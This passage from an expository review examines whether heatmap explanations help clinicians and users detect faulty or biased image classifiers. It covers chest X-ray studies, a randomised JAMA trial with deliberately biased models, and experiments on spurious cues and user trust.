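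Two radiologists in the Hyderabad study also judged the heatmaps in 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the marked areas, but the radiologists rated MedGemma's higher. The team suggests that a broader heatmap may be more useful than a tight one because radiologists often want to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. Two readers are too few to establish what radiologists generally prefer, but their ratings show that doctors don't always find the heatmap with the higher overlap score more helpful.

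*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) measured how much of MedGemma's internal attention fell inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays. The share was 3.7%, lower than when the researchers shifted the boxes (4.2%) or placed them at random far away (5.2%). But ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays produced heatmaps that matched the correct markings much better than they matched shuffled ones, so the poor result for the text-and-picture models doesn't apply to every network.

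A correct answer doesn't guarantee a well-placed heatmap either. In an example from *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), four models correctly answered a question about an X-ray with metal hardware near the left shoulder, but only the medically trained models' heatmaps were concentrated around the hardware.

All these studies measure how well heatmaps agree with radiologists, not how accurately they show what the model relied on. If a network recognises pneumonia by a metal token in the corner of the image, a heatmap that correctly marks the token scores worse than one that always marks the lungs and so hides the fault. The anatomical averages, for example, agree well with the radiologists but don't describe any model.

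### Cues that people suspect and cues that they don't

An explanation would be most valuable if it revealed a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in training pictures, so they knew which models relied on them. They examined heatmaps, methods that measure a model's use of a named concept, and methods that rank training pictures by their influence on an answer.

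Users are much more likely to discover a wrong reason from an explanation if they already suspect it. Someone who suspects that the model relies on a text tag in the corner can compare that corner in the heatmaps of pictures with and without the tag. Without that suspicion, a user mostly sees pictures on which the model behaves normally, and has to realise that a bright patch in a few of the heatmaps means something. Concept methods depend even more on a suspicion, because the user must first name the concept to test.

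When the users didn't know the cue, none of the three kinds of explanation revealed it effectively. The explanations worked especially poorly for cues that don't stand out, such as a blurred background. A blur has no outline and covers no object, so a heatmap that marks the background gives the viewer little idea which feature of the background matters. The traces of image processing in the hospital X-rays are cues of this kind.

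Heatmaps also sometimes seemed to show that a model relied on a planted cue when it didn't. Methods that respond to edges, like those that failed the scrambling test, could easily cause this error, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. A hospital that acted on such a heatmap might discard a sound classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this failure is. It compares explanations from models that have learned a planted cue with explanations from models that haven't, and concludes that some methods may be effective even if the cue is unknown. But the comparison is most useful to someone who has both sets of explanations, and a hospital with one classifier usually has no clean version to compare it with. Even with one, it would have to work out what the difference means.

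The wolf and husky experiment fits this division. Most of the students noticed the snow once they saw the explanations, but snow is visible and easy to name, it filled a large part of the pictures, and the researchers had just asked how the classifier told the animals apart. Delzer and Bender also relied on knowing the cue when they grouped heatmaps by hand.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study in the medical journal *JAMA*, tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary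 disease.

Each participant first judged two cases alone, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six cases with a model's prediction. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The researchers chose at random which participants also saw heatmaps.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
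|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions hurt participants' performance far more than the standard ones helped it. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps may still help against bias. At the upper end they would undo more than half the damage, but participants would still have done better without the biased model.

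The heatmaps in this study could mark areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, so the faults were in principle easy to see. But participants had to notice them, infer that the prediction was unreliable, and then disregard it. A failure at any of these steps would produce the same result, so the study can't show which step needs improvement.

The participants also judged short written cases and had no chance to get to know the models. It is hard to discover a pattern, such as a tendency to predict pneumonia in old patients, from three biased predictions. Doctors who use one system for months might notice it, but they might also come to rely on the system and check it less.

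### More trust without better judgement

*HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested explanations of predictions about ordinary photographs with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered Grad-CAM and three models whose design provides the explanation: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, and two models that compare parts of a picture with stored prototypes. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the answer they thought was correct, with a 25% chance of guessing right.

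The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and they weren't distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. These results matter for Rudin's proposal to replace heatmaps with inherently interpretable models, because the prototype models are among the leading examples for images. People's judgments of which image parts were similar also differed from these models' judgments. A user who can follow "this patch resembles that one" may therefore still be unable to tell when the comparison is wrong.

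Explanations can also raise confidence where the advice is good. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists used a system that marked parts of a skin lesion and named the medical features it had found there. They were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than when they used one without explanations, but their diagnoses weren't significantly more accurate.

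Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if it would fall with a worse model. The study of dermatologists didn't include a worse model, so it can't show whether their extra trust meets this condition. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did see wrong predictions, and often believed them.

### Judging a model and judging an answer

Defenders of inspection can reply that these trials used the wrong task. Explanations have worked best when someone used them to judge a model as a whole, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison of two text classifiers and Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of the horse photographs. In both, people saw a pattern across several answers and could ignore a single misleading explanation. The doctors in the *JAMA* study had to decide about one patient at a time and had no way to test a suspicion.

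Chapagai and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When they moved the DenseNet to X-rays from Stanford, its heatmaps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings. A hospital could notice such a shift over hundreds of X-rays without knowing the correct diagnoses. But the transformer's heatmaps shifted in both directions, so a shift shows that something about the X-rays has changed, but not whether the answers have got worse.

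Heatmaps also helped detect findings that the networks had missed. At Stanford, adding E to a formula refitted to local cases improved its detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. These gains required X-rays that local radiologists had already labelled, and the direction of the relation between E and missed findings had to be relearned at each site.

Another reply, from Rudin, is that the failures count only against post hoc methods. The scrambling test supports this, since a model that computes its answer from readable steps can't display steps unrelated to that answer. But the test doesn't show that people will notice a bad step, and the results for prototype models in *HIVE* give reason to doubt that they will. A short list of rules about a patient's age and past illnesses may be easier to check than a comparison of feather patterns, but this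 is due as much to the kind of data as to the kind of model.

Chapagai and colleagues recommend that a hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays of its own use them to adjust the classifier's thresholds and confidence scores before any check based on heatmaps. The DenseNet detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, although it still ranked the Stanford X-rays well by how likely they were to show fluid. The threshold that suited the NIH was wrong for Stanford, and a heatmap beside each X-ray wouldn't have corrected it.
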